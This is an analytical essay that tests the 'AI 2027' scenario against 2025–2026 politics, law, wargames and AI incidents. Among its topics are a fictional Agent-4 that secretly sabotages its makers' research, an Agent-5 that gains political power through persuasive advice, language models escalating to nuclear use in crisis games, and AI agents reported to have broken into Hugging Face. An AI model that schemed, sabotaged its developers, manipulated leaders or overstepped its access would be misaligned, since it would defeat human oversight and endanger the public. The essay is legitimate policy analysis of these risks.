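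Parts of the article sound like *AI 2027*. According to an AFP report in Shorouk News, *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر*, Chen called AI the main arena of global technological competition. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber as grave risks to China's critical infrastructure because they are good at finding flaws in software. He wrote that the recent war between America and Iran had shown that the more technologically advanced side now has the battlefield advantage. He wanted China to become self-reliant in key technologies, including advanced chips. But he did not mention existential risk or slowing down, and neither report mentions him discussing a race to AGI.

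A security minister's article shows what the leadership is willing to have said in public, which may differ from what it tells the army or plans in secret. A minister responsible for political control will also naturally emphasise threats to it. Kommersant's *Министр госбезопасности Китая заявил об опасностях ИИ для страны* reports that the two governments had planned talks for September on the risks of the most advanced models. A government can join such talks because it is worried, because it is behind, or because it wants to learn what the other side knows.

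Beijing would find it hard to hide the race that the story describes. Companies would lose most of their new chips, leading researchers would move to a guarded compound, and a huge data centre would rise beside a nuclear plant. As an invented example, suppose an analyst began with a 30 per cent belief that China had started such a programme, and thought it had a 30 per cent chance of staying out of public view for a few months. If there were no programme, the analyst would expect to see no sign of one 95 per cent of the time. Seeing no sign would then cut the analyst's belief in a programme from 30 per cent to about 12 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95)), which lowers the estimate without ruling a programme out. American intelligence agencies could learn a good deal more from satellites and intercepts.

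On the public evidence, *AI 2027* was about right that Beijing would treat AI as a strategic threat by mid-2026 and probably wrong that it would respond with a national AGI project. This could change the scenario's ending. Without the early start at Tianwan, Chinese companies would have less compute in one place and weaker security in February 2027, so the American cyberattacks might work. DeepCent would probably be more than two months behind in October, unless the theft of Agent-2 prompted the leadership to act. A committee that knew this could stop using Agent-4 at less risk. But its members would have to hear about China's lag from somebody other than OpenBrain, and believe it, while the people who wanted to continue were still telling them that China was close behind.

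## Congress, courts and the Pentagon bureaucracy

All ten votes on the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* belong to company leaders or executive branch officials. No legislator sits on the committee, and no judge reviews its decisions. The scenario explains why in its February 2027 section, where OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the AI Safety Institute. OpenBrain wants to please the executive branch because it is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". A footnote rules out Congress and the courts: "Too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop." The record of 2025 and 2026 supports some of these claims much better than others.

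Congress acts in the story but never affects the race. After the October 2027 leak, legislators subpoena officials, executives and alignment researchers, and many in the opposition party call stopping AI their top priority. In the Race ending, this has no effect. In the Slowdown ending, Congress passes payments for displaced workers, like those made during the pandemic. During the 2028 campaign, the opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AIs, and the Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow. The story skips the November 2026 congressional elections, which decide which party controls the committees that issue subpoenas in each chamber. It also has no Senate vote on the July 2028 treaty, although approval would take a two-thirds majority if the President submitted it as a treaty.

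The government acts mainly through a contract. In late 2026 the Pentagon hires OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, under a type of agreement that avoids most procurement rules. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they are not at all confident in this mechanism and chose it to be concrete. The President adds security requirements to the contract in February 2027, staff have to obtain clearances under it in May, and the White House amends it in October to create the Oversight Committee. The committee's authority over Agent-4 therefore rests on an amended defence contract rather than a statute.

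The US government considers stronger measures but puts them off. In February cabinet officials discuss nationalising OpenBrain, but some call it premature. A staffer drafts a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalisation, and the President's advisers, who are technology executives, warn him that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". In August officials plan to use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' data centres. AI 2027 concedes in a footnote that this would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted, and suggests buying them off. In the Slowdown ending, the executives accept token payments and join the merged project without suing.

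One hold-out could bring the matter to court, and the best precedent suggests that a court could act in time. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. A district judge ruled against him three weeks later, and the Supreme Court agreed on 2 June by six votes to three. Truman had claimed the power without a statute, whereas the President in *AI 2027* has one, so the government's case would be stronger. But the Supreme Court ruled about eight weeks after the seizure, which is roughly the time between the August plan and the October vote. Executives can decline to sue, but shareholders who got a token payment for equipment worth billions of dollars would have a strong reason to.

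### Who would write the strike plan

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison offered alternatives to the common practice of explaining a government's actions as if one person had chosen them. In his account, agencies follow their own procedures, and policy comes out of bargaining among officials whose views depend heavily on their jobs. In October 1962, about ten days passed between the decision to photograph western Cuba and the flight that found the Soviet missiles, partly because the CIA and the Air Force argued over who should fly the plane. When Kennedy's advisers asked about a small air strike on the missile sites, the Air Force offered a large one, with hundreds of sorties, and would not promise to destroy every missile.

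*AI 2027* describes the plan for attacking Chinese data centres in one sentence. Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii would probably write it, and the Joint Staff would review it. The Air Force would propose bombers, and the Navy would propose submarines with cruise missiles. Cyber Command would ask to try cyberattacks again, although those in February had failed. Planners would want to destroy radars and air defences before sending aircraft to Tianwan, so the limited last resort the President had asked for could easily grow from a plan to hit one site into a plan for an air campaign along the Chinese coast.

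The State Department would object that Japan must agree to the use of its bases, and that Russia supplied reactors at Tianwan and has been building two more there, so the attack might kill Russian engineers. The Energy Department would estimate how much radiation the attack would release, and lawyers would ask whether the military gain could justify it. The officers responsible for defending Taiwan would resist using long-range missiles they expect to need there. Somebody would also have to estimate how many months the attack would delay DeepCent, when America has no sources inside the project.

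The White House would not need to tell Congress about the plan. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, so the report could come after the missiles had landed. "Deferential" is a fair description of Congress on the use of force. President Trump bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 without a congressional vote, and within a week the Senate voted 53 to 47 against a resolution to restrain him.

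Paying for the plan would involve Congress more. Writing it costs little, but carrying it out takes missiles, tanker aircraft and training, and the Pentagon prepares its budgets about two years ahead. Each service would prefer the money to come from another service's budget. A large emergency purchase would need an appropriation, and a few senior legislators would want to know the purpose of the missiles.

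Planning a strike would also bring in many more people than the 50 officials who have full knowledge of Agent-2 in January 2027. Those 50 include 15 from the White House, 5 from the AI Safety Institute, and 10 each from the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the government's cyber defence agency. None comes from the State Department or Congress. Most of the additional people would learn only the target, and military planners often keep secrets well.

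The main effect would come in October, when the committee already regards physical strikes as extreme. Members who had seen the Pentagon's actual plan, including the reactors, the Russian engineers and the guess at how much delay strikes would cause, would probably have found strikes even less attractive as a way to buy time. That could strengthen the case for either a treaty or racing, which would make the committee's choice harder.

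Stephen Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) makes the classic objection to Allison, arguing that the president chooses his advisers and decides whom to listen to, so the agencies' rivalries matter only as far as he lets them. This fits *AI 2027* well, since its President takes advice on nationalisation from technology executives and hears little from anyone else. A president can rely on a small circle of advisers, at least until he needs the rest of the government to carry out his decision.

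### Getting out of bed

Richard Danzig, who was Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton and sits on RAND's board, thinks the Pentagon knows that AI matters but is slow to act on it. In a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said the Pentagon doesn't need a wake-up call but does need "to get out of bed".

His explanation resembles Allison's. The Army cares most about land, the Navy about the sea and the Air Force about the air. No service is devoted to cyber operations, so the military undervalues them in budgets and promotions. Cyber Command borrows much of its civilian staff from the National Security Agency for two or three years, after which they return to careers in intelligence. Private companies that fail to adapt go out of business, but an armed service has no competitor to replace it. "We're not generating alternative Navies," he said. Senior officers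 can't move money from one service to another, so change requires determined civilian leaders working with open-minded officers, and he saw too few determined civilian leaders.

Danzig also described a habit of waiting for a perfect answer. When he pushed in the 1990s to vaccinate some troops against anthrax, some members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat. He thinks hopes for AGI now give officials a similar excuse to wait. Teddy Collins, who helped write the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, encountered the opposite problem. Officials told him that AI might speed up one particular process by 30 per cent in 18 months, but they didn't consider anything larger.

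AI 2027 depicts the Pentagon as slow in late 2026, but not later on. In December 2027 of the Race ending, a month after OpenBrain first uses Agent-5 internally, military leaders and cabinet officials talk to it for hours a day, and secure copies handle their classified information. During 2028 the armed forces accept its weapons and take humans out of the loop.

Danzig's argument counts far more against the rapid build-up of new weapons than against the use of AI as an adviser. A general who takes advice from an AI needs a login and permission to use it, and the Army doesn't have to give up a division. Large numbers of new weapons require factories, money and training, and they threaten existing budgets. The scenario describes Agent-5 as extraordinarily persuasive, but the services would still want different things even if it persuaded every admiral separately. Since Agent-5 gains its political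 influence through advice, a realistically slow Pentagon would delay the robot armies of 2028 without protecting the government from the AI.

Danzig said that Congress works "more as a brake or an accelerator than as a steering wheel". It can fund a reform or deny it money, and it can reject a nominee for promotion, but it can't choose the nominee or supervise a programme from day to day. This is consistent with the footnote, even though a brake is what the safety researchers want, because Congress slows projects mostly by withholding money, and private investors pay for most of OpenBrain's data centres. To stop the company, Congress would have to pass a law that the President would probably veto.

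### The Pentagon against Anthropic

*AI 2027* assumes that the leading company and the executive branch want much the same thing. Events in 2026 cast doubt on that assumption. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Thubron, in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. The Pentagon then sought to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and the company refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly called Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to foreign adversaries, and he issued the formal determination on 3 March. Contractors now have to certify that they don't use Claude in their military work.

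The government relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In California, a federal judge first blocked a broader ban. In August Judge Rita Lin found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals declined to suspend the designation during the case but agreed to speed the case up. It described the company's likely losses as mainly financial and the Pentagon's interest as procurement during an active war.

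On 25 September that court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions, but said the legal question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Other federal agencies may still buy Claude.

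On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that companies could otherwise be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A week later, 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, supported the company. They noted that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before making it formally, and called this "conclusion first and justification later" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,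 expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The litigation supports the footnote's claim about speed. Nearly seven months passed between the formal designation and the September ruling, even though the court hurried. A similar case begun in the month Agent-2 was stolen would end in September 2027, when Agent-4 is already running, and the losing side could still ask for a rehearing. The litigation gives less support to the footnote's claim about deference, since one federal court ruled firmly against the government while another deferred to it.

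The dispute is also evidence against Allison's account in one respect. If the former officials are right, the Secretary decided before the required review took place, which is closer to the small circle in *AI 2027* than to bargaining among agencies. But a court blocked the wider ban and civilian agencies kept their access, so the result wasn't what the Secretary alone would have chosen.

A bigger difficulty for *AI 2027* is that the Pentagon gave up a leading American model during a war, in a dispute over who sets the terms of use. The former officials say that the Pentagon remained interested in Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Fear of China overrides such disputes in the scenario but did not in 2026, although real officials may have been less afraid than the fictional ones. Danzig had argued in 2025 that a company working closely with the Pentagon could ask for reassurances in return, but the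 Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after it asked for two.

A similar quarrel in early 2027 could move the government's work to a rival and leave OpenBrain without the President's support. It could also lead OpenBrain to accept whatever the government asks. The former officials fear this second outcome because they think the ruling would discourage companies from building safeguards at all.

The September ruling might also help someone who wants to slow down. Suppose that in October 2027 a Pentagon official reads the memo about Agent-4. A supplier whose model secretly sabotages its own makers' research looks like a supply chain risk under Katsas's reasoning, because motive doesn't matter. It may look like one under Henderson's too, because the sabotage is neither honest nor upfront. The Secretary could then bar OpenBrain's models from military work within days, and a court would probably uphold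 him. He couldn't stop OpenBrain from using Agent-4 internally, but the committee would vote knowing that the Pentagon no longer trusted the product.

### What Congress and the White House did

The description of Congress as "too divided" is only partly right. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. Earlier that year both parties had backed a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The defence authorisation act of December 2025 told the Pentagon to set up a committee on the long-term implications of advanced AI, including AGI. But when Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 to make developers submit advanced models for federal evaluation, it did not quickly become law. A year later OpenAI,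 OpenBrain's closest real counterpart, was asking for mandatory national rules. Legislators could agree to block a measure, punish a specific harm or order a study, but they had not agreed on how to control the most capable models.

Investigations moved faster than legislation. Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry by early September, about eight weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had begun an industry-wide investigation even before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). *AI 2027* has no equivalent of the FTC, which could demand documents from OpenBrain without waiting for a whistleblower. However, FTC cases can last for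 years, and a president who supports the company might discourage an investigation.

The President's public position resembled that of his fictional counterpart in the Race ending, who won't stop while he is winning. On 13 September a reporter at a golf tournament in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down, and he answered, "Whoever wins AI wins." The next day he said that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president, according to an opinion article on Common Dreams that cites the Associated Press.

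In the scenario, OpenBrain's leaders urge the President to keep racing. But on 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on his own industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within an hour. Vice President Vance called companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse. Kokotajlo and colleagues foresaw a White House that wouldn't slow down, but not that the heads of leading companies would be asking it to. The executives' calls to slow down don't settle how OpenBrain's members of the committee would vote, because an executive may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still vote to continue when a rival is two months behind.

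At the end of the month the White House introduced oversight similar to the scenario's. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 4 October the President named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). Like the Oversight Committee, these arrangements came from the executive and the companies, without a new statute. They cover several companies, while the committee covers only OpenBrain, and they provide for outside auditors, which OpenBrain doesn't have when the committee votes.

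### What the states can require

The footnote mentions state governments only in noting that the White House could help OpenBrain "by preempting state legislation". That had not happened by October 2026. The President signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an order cannot repeal them. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the developers of the most capable models, was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the month Agent-2 appears in the story. Illinois passed a narrower law in 2025 that stops AI from acting as a therapist.

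California's SB 53 matters most because OpenBrain's staff work in San Francisco. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law also protects certain safety staff who disclose such dangers.

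Agent-4 closely fits that description, and OpenBrain would have to decide whether to tell California before the committee met. Its lawyers could argue that the evidence was circumstantial, as the company's leaders do in the story, and the Pentagon could classify the information. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be trivial for a company worth more than $1 trillion. Even so, someone at OpenBrain would have to sign a report or decide in writing not to send one, and the remaining safety staff would have someone they could lawfully talk to. A warning could then reach the governor of California before the *New York Times* published anything. He couldn't shut down Agent-4, but he could call members of the committee before they voted.

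## How governments act in a crisis

By the time a governor could call members of the Oversight Committee, the committee would be in a crisis, meaning a situation with high stakes, little time and poor information. It would have at most a few weeks to decide what to do about Agent-4. The evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned is circumstantial, and nobody can check the estimate of DeepCent's progress.

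Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that leaders recognize the crisis late but then understand it fairly well. From August 2027, the American and Chinese governments worry about roughly the right things. Diplomacy still fails, first when Chinese overtures lead nowhere and again when the President refuses a treaty. In 2028, leaders turn to AI for advice, which shapes most of their decisions.

Delay helped in the Cuban missile crisis partly because it let officials change their minds. Peter W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, argues in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the frantic early days and later dropped them. Leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, he writes, and it takes hours of argument to expose the bad ones. Kennedy's advisers leaned towards an air strike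 on the first day, so a vote that evening might have started a war.

No government has yet faced AGI. The evidence about what officials would do comes from exercises and from the smaller AI incidents of 2026.

### Exercises with human players

In the tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027*, participants play roles such as the President, the Chinese leadership, the leading company or the AI systems themselves. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project says it checks whether a scenario is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. It values the exercises because each player follows the incentives of a role, so the results are roughly in equilibrium.

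Having one person play a whole government also limits what the games can show. The person playing China settles in minutes what the Politburo, the army and the security ministry might dispute for weeks, and has no budget to protect or reason to misread a diplomatic cable. *AI 2027* doesn't report how many of the games ended in a treaty or a war, so readers can't tell whether either of its endings was typical.

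A reader objected that equilibrium is a poor guide to the behavior of a president whose tariffs and export controls seem to follow ego or whim. AI Futures Project replied that it uses equilibrium only as a sanity check, and that a plan is weaker if it needs a major actor to ignore its own incentives. That is a fair answer for a plan, but *AI 2027* was a forecast, and forecasters also have to allow for the mistakes that leaders are likely to make.

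Intelligence Rising, an older game about an AI race, has a longer published record, including a 2024 report by its facilitators on 43 sessions over four years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them last, and unexpected crises could change the whole course of a game. Diplomacy is also fragile in *AI 2027*, but the two governments in the story don't reach an agreement until 2028 or 2029, whereas in the sessions the trouble often came after an agreement.

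In RAND's Infinite Potential exercises on AGI, players take the roles of the cabinet officials who advise an American president on national security. In one exercise, Robot Insurgency, AI-enabled cyberattacks damage American infrastructure and kill people, and the players must act before they know whether the attacker is a foreign government, a terrorist group or AI agents acting on their own. RAND reported in 2025 that the response depended heavily on who was responsible. All the players are on the American side, so the exercise can't show how Beijing would react to their choices.

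The largest test with human players concerns hacking rather than AGI. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, ran it with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer. Their 580 players formed teams that acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with a rival. Some teams had a cyber weapon that worked against the enemy's nuclear command network, and some learned that their own network was vulnerable. The researchers found no immediate pressure on vulnerable teams to strike first, before they lost the ability to strike at all. They saw more danger in teams' confidence in their cyber weapon, because it encouraged aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams were more inclined to automate launch or let subordinates order it, much as Goldstein and Salib predict for states that fear a rival's AGI.

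The players were not heads of state and the crisis was invented, so the result is suggestive at best. In the game, the overconfident side caused more trouble than the frightened one, a risk the scenarios somewhat neglect. Most writing about the race focuses on what China will do when it is frightened. In February 2028 of the Slowdown ending, the overconfident side is America, whose President gambles that a war would end in a deal before it went nuclear.

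Canada's government held a discussion rather than a game. On 26 March 2025, about a week before *AI 2027* appeared, its Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, brought about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives to Ottawa for a day. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the five worlds of 2030 that the group considered. The organisers built them from the pace of progress, how well people can control AI, and the number of developers at the frontier:

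| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About as capable as now, easier to control | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | People gradually lose their say in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | "Hyperwar" between their owners |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | At least one superintelligence nobody controls | Extinction |

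Participants recommended arms control agreements among the leading AI powers and limits on the use of AI in key military decisions. They also suggested agreed protocols for sabotage and retaliation, so that neither side would escalate by surprise. *AI 2027* includes no such measures. If the leading powers won't cooperate, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want other governments to lay the foundations of an agreement that those powers could join later.

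Nobody at the Ottawa workshop had to make a decision under time pressure, so it shows what worries officials but not how they would act in a crisis. Still, officials from one of America's closest intelligence partners spent a working day on superintelligence more than two years before the White House in the story takes it seriously. They would probably understand the significance of a leaked memo about Agent-4 sooner than the story's officials do.

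RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) contains eight long-run scenarios that start from states rather than from a company. They differ mainly in how concentrated AGI development is and in who gains from it, which might be America, its rivals or the AI itself. In one, "Mushroom Cloud Computing", a war stops AGI from arriving, an outcome *AI 2027* doesn't include. The RAND scenarios are sketches, without the month-by-month steps that make *AI 2027* easy to criticise, and they can't be used to predict how a committee would vote. But a reader who sees eight outcomes side by side is less likely to mistake one for the expected future.

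### Language models as players

Schneider also helped to run two early experiments in which language models replaced people. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes both. In one, models ran fictional countries, and most of them escalated suddenly and unpredictably, in rare cases using nuclear weapons. In the other, a crisis between America and China with no nuclear options, models could be more aggressive than national security experts given the same scenario, and small changes to the scenario altered the models' choices.

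In the best-known study of this kind, *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each turn, both sides choose simultaneously from 30 options, adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder, that range from surrender to thermonuclear launch. A model assesses the situation, predicts its rival's move, then gives a public signal and a private action, which need not match. The program occasionally replaces the chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and only the side that had the accident knows it was one.

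The models used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent, a figure that newspapers repeated widely. All-out attacks on the other side's homeland were rare. No model ever gave way or withdrew, even under acute pressure; at most, they reduced the violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance.

The 95 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it depends heavily on how long the games lasted. They ran for 329 turns in all, or about 16 each, and both sides chose an action on every turn, making about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent one-in-ten chance of being a nuclear strike, at least one strike would still occur in 96 per cent of games (1 − 0.9^31). The rules also made a quiet ending unlikely. Every game had a winner, and 86 per cent ended in a knockout. The Cuban crisis, by contrast, ended with a private bargain over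 American missiles in Turkey.

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the data company Scale AI, got much lower figures by asking single questions. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models answered every version of them five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8 and 23 per cent of answers, and almost all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation at all. If a model had a 1.9 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon at each choice, it would use one in about 45 per cent of games with 31 choices. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the pressure of Payne's game and from differences between the models.

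The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, so a president who asked such a system once would not know whether asking again would produce the same advice. The advice also varied by country. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which may be sensible, since North Korea's position differs from France's.

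Payne's finding about deadlines matters more for *AI 2027* than the 95 per cent figure does. In games with no time limit, Claude won every match against the other models and GPT-5.2 won none. With a deadline, Claude won a third of its matches and GPT-5.2 won three-quarters. GPT-5.2 had seemed passive, but it became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it was about to lose at the deadline. These results come from very few games, including only four defeats for GPT-5.2 without a deadline. If the pattern is real, officials who had tested an AI adviser in quiet months would have learned little about how it behaves in a month like October 2027.

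Singer thinks such studies have taken attention away from more likely dangers. He argues that no government will let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, partly because nobody has any data on how to fight a nuclear war, and an enemy could manipulate whatever the system sees. He also argues that presidents have too much confidence in themselves to give up the biggest decision of their lives. In late 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch, which Singer says was easy because neither would have considered giving it that authority. Researchers who went through more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none about nuclear decisions. Singer expects AI to raise the risk of war in other ways, by intensifying the arms race, giving leaders mistaken or faked information, and shortening the time they have to respond.

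Singer is persuasive about delegated launch, but *AI 2027* doesn't depend on it. In that scenario, Agent-5 gains its influence by giving good advice for months. Singer may also be right that leaders wouldn't blindly follow a machine against their own judgement. But an adviser that has been right every day for a year has helped to form that judgement, so it doesn't have to overrule it.

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay argues that the King's College games offer little insight into real escalation. He gives AI models military doctrine, historical cases and concrete scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and runs them hundreds of times. In his simulations, states tend to use nuclear weapons first when they are about to lose a regional war, rather than when the state itself is about to fall. Nuclear use usually stays limited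 and seldom brings a clean victory. His exercises with human players gave similar results. If he is right, the nuclear danger in *AI 2027* would be greatest if the military moves around Taiwan led to a war that China was losing, which the scenario does not cover. A General Secretary who was only losing the AI race would be less likely to use a nuclear weapon.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

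In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which gives a full account of their reporting, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials decided to look at the report more closely.

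An analyst at Special Operations Command had put information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. The formatting may have done as much harm as the mistake. Officers have learned to trust reports in that format because somebody used to have to check the contents before producing one.

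Every published account goes back to CNN, which relied on four unnamed sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One source said the report "almost started a war", and Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, says the incident could have led to human extinction, which seems too strong. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly believed that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed it for weeks until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. China was furious, but the dispute did not lead to war.

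Analysts can make this kind of mistake without AI, but in 2026 American forces came close to boarding the ship because of a report that one person with a chatbot could write. Biddle's other point holds up better. He complains that the technology industry worries about machines with bad intentions, when this model worked under direct human supervision. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the President receives AI advice in late 2027, after Agent-5 has proved itself. In reality, unreliable AI advice reached military commanders eighteen months earlier, from lower in the hierarchy. The Pentagon was encouraging staff to use AI. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a plan to make it available to about three million military and civilian staff.

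The officials checked in time, but nobody has explained what made them look again. The reason they did is the most important thing to know about the episode, because a rule that makes officials check is far better than relying on luck.

### From Hugging Face to the incident channel

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face resembled RAND's Robot Insurgency on a small scale, with no deaths. Officials could not have known which of RAND's three culprits was behind the attack until OpenAI traced it to its own agents, nine days after it began. They also depended on OpenAI, the company responsible, to tell them.

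The official response was political rather than military. By 23 July members of the House had unveiled a bill that would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. Biddle also mentions a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to halt AI development. The Senate inquiry and the White House accord followed in September. Nobody had to make a decision within hours, because the agents were not attacking anything that lives depended on and OpenAI could switch them off. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a president would act if a decision were needed that quickly. It does show that a frightening incident can make AI a higher priority for several parts of a government at once, whereas in *AI 2027* the government learns of almost everything from OpenBrain.

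Before Trump met Xi in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named weaponised AI and runaway AI as dangers for the two leaders to discuss, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. On 25 September, after the two presidents met again, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios described the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. On 26 September, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News and the Associated Press reported.

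The two names suggest that the governments don't agree on what they are discussing. A dialogue on superintelligence is about a future danger that may call for a halt. A dialogue on AI could be about chips, deepfakes or trade, and Beijing can attend it without accepting that superintelligence is near. Still, *AI 2027* was too pessimistic about talks between the governments, since it has no working channel of any sort in August 2027 and the real governments had announced one eleven months earlier.

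A crisis channel would change a scenario's ending only if governments used it. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct teletype link in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War in June 1967, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the aircraft he was sending to the ship were not joining the war. Washington's channel with Beijing has a worse record. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined.

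Adding a channel between Washington and Beijing to the story would help most in February 2027, when each side could use it to explain its movements around Taiwan. It would also have helped with the Chinese ship, but only after someone discovered that the report was false. In October 2027 Washington could use it to warn Beijing that Agent-4 appears to be sabotaging its makers' research. DeepCent has been building on a stolen OpenBrain model, so the warning would be relevant to China's own systems, which Chinese experts could then check. Beijing might think the message was a trick to slow DeepCent down. But the General Secretary believes his own experts' evidence of misalignment by November, and if a warning brought that forward by a few weeks, the committee would know when it voted that China was also frightened of its own AI.

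### Why arms control fits AI badly

International relations theorists disagree about whether rivals will cooperate against a danger that could destroy them both. Scholars who emphasise institutions expect states to cooperate if both would gain and each can check what the other does. Realists reply that each state also worries about gaining less than its rival. The first attempt to control nuclear weapons supports the realists. In 1946 America proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but would have given up its own bombs only once the controls were working. Moscow refused, because until then America would be the only country with the bomb. Both governments understood the danger, but they did not limit testing by treaty until 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them and when both had large arsenals.

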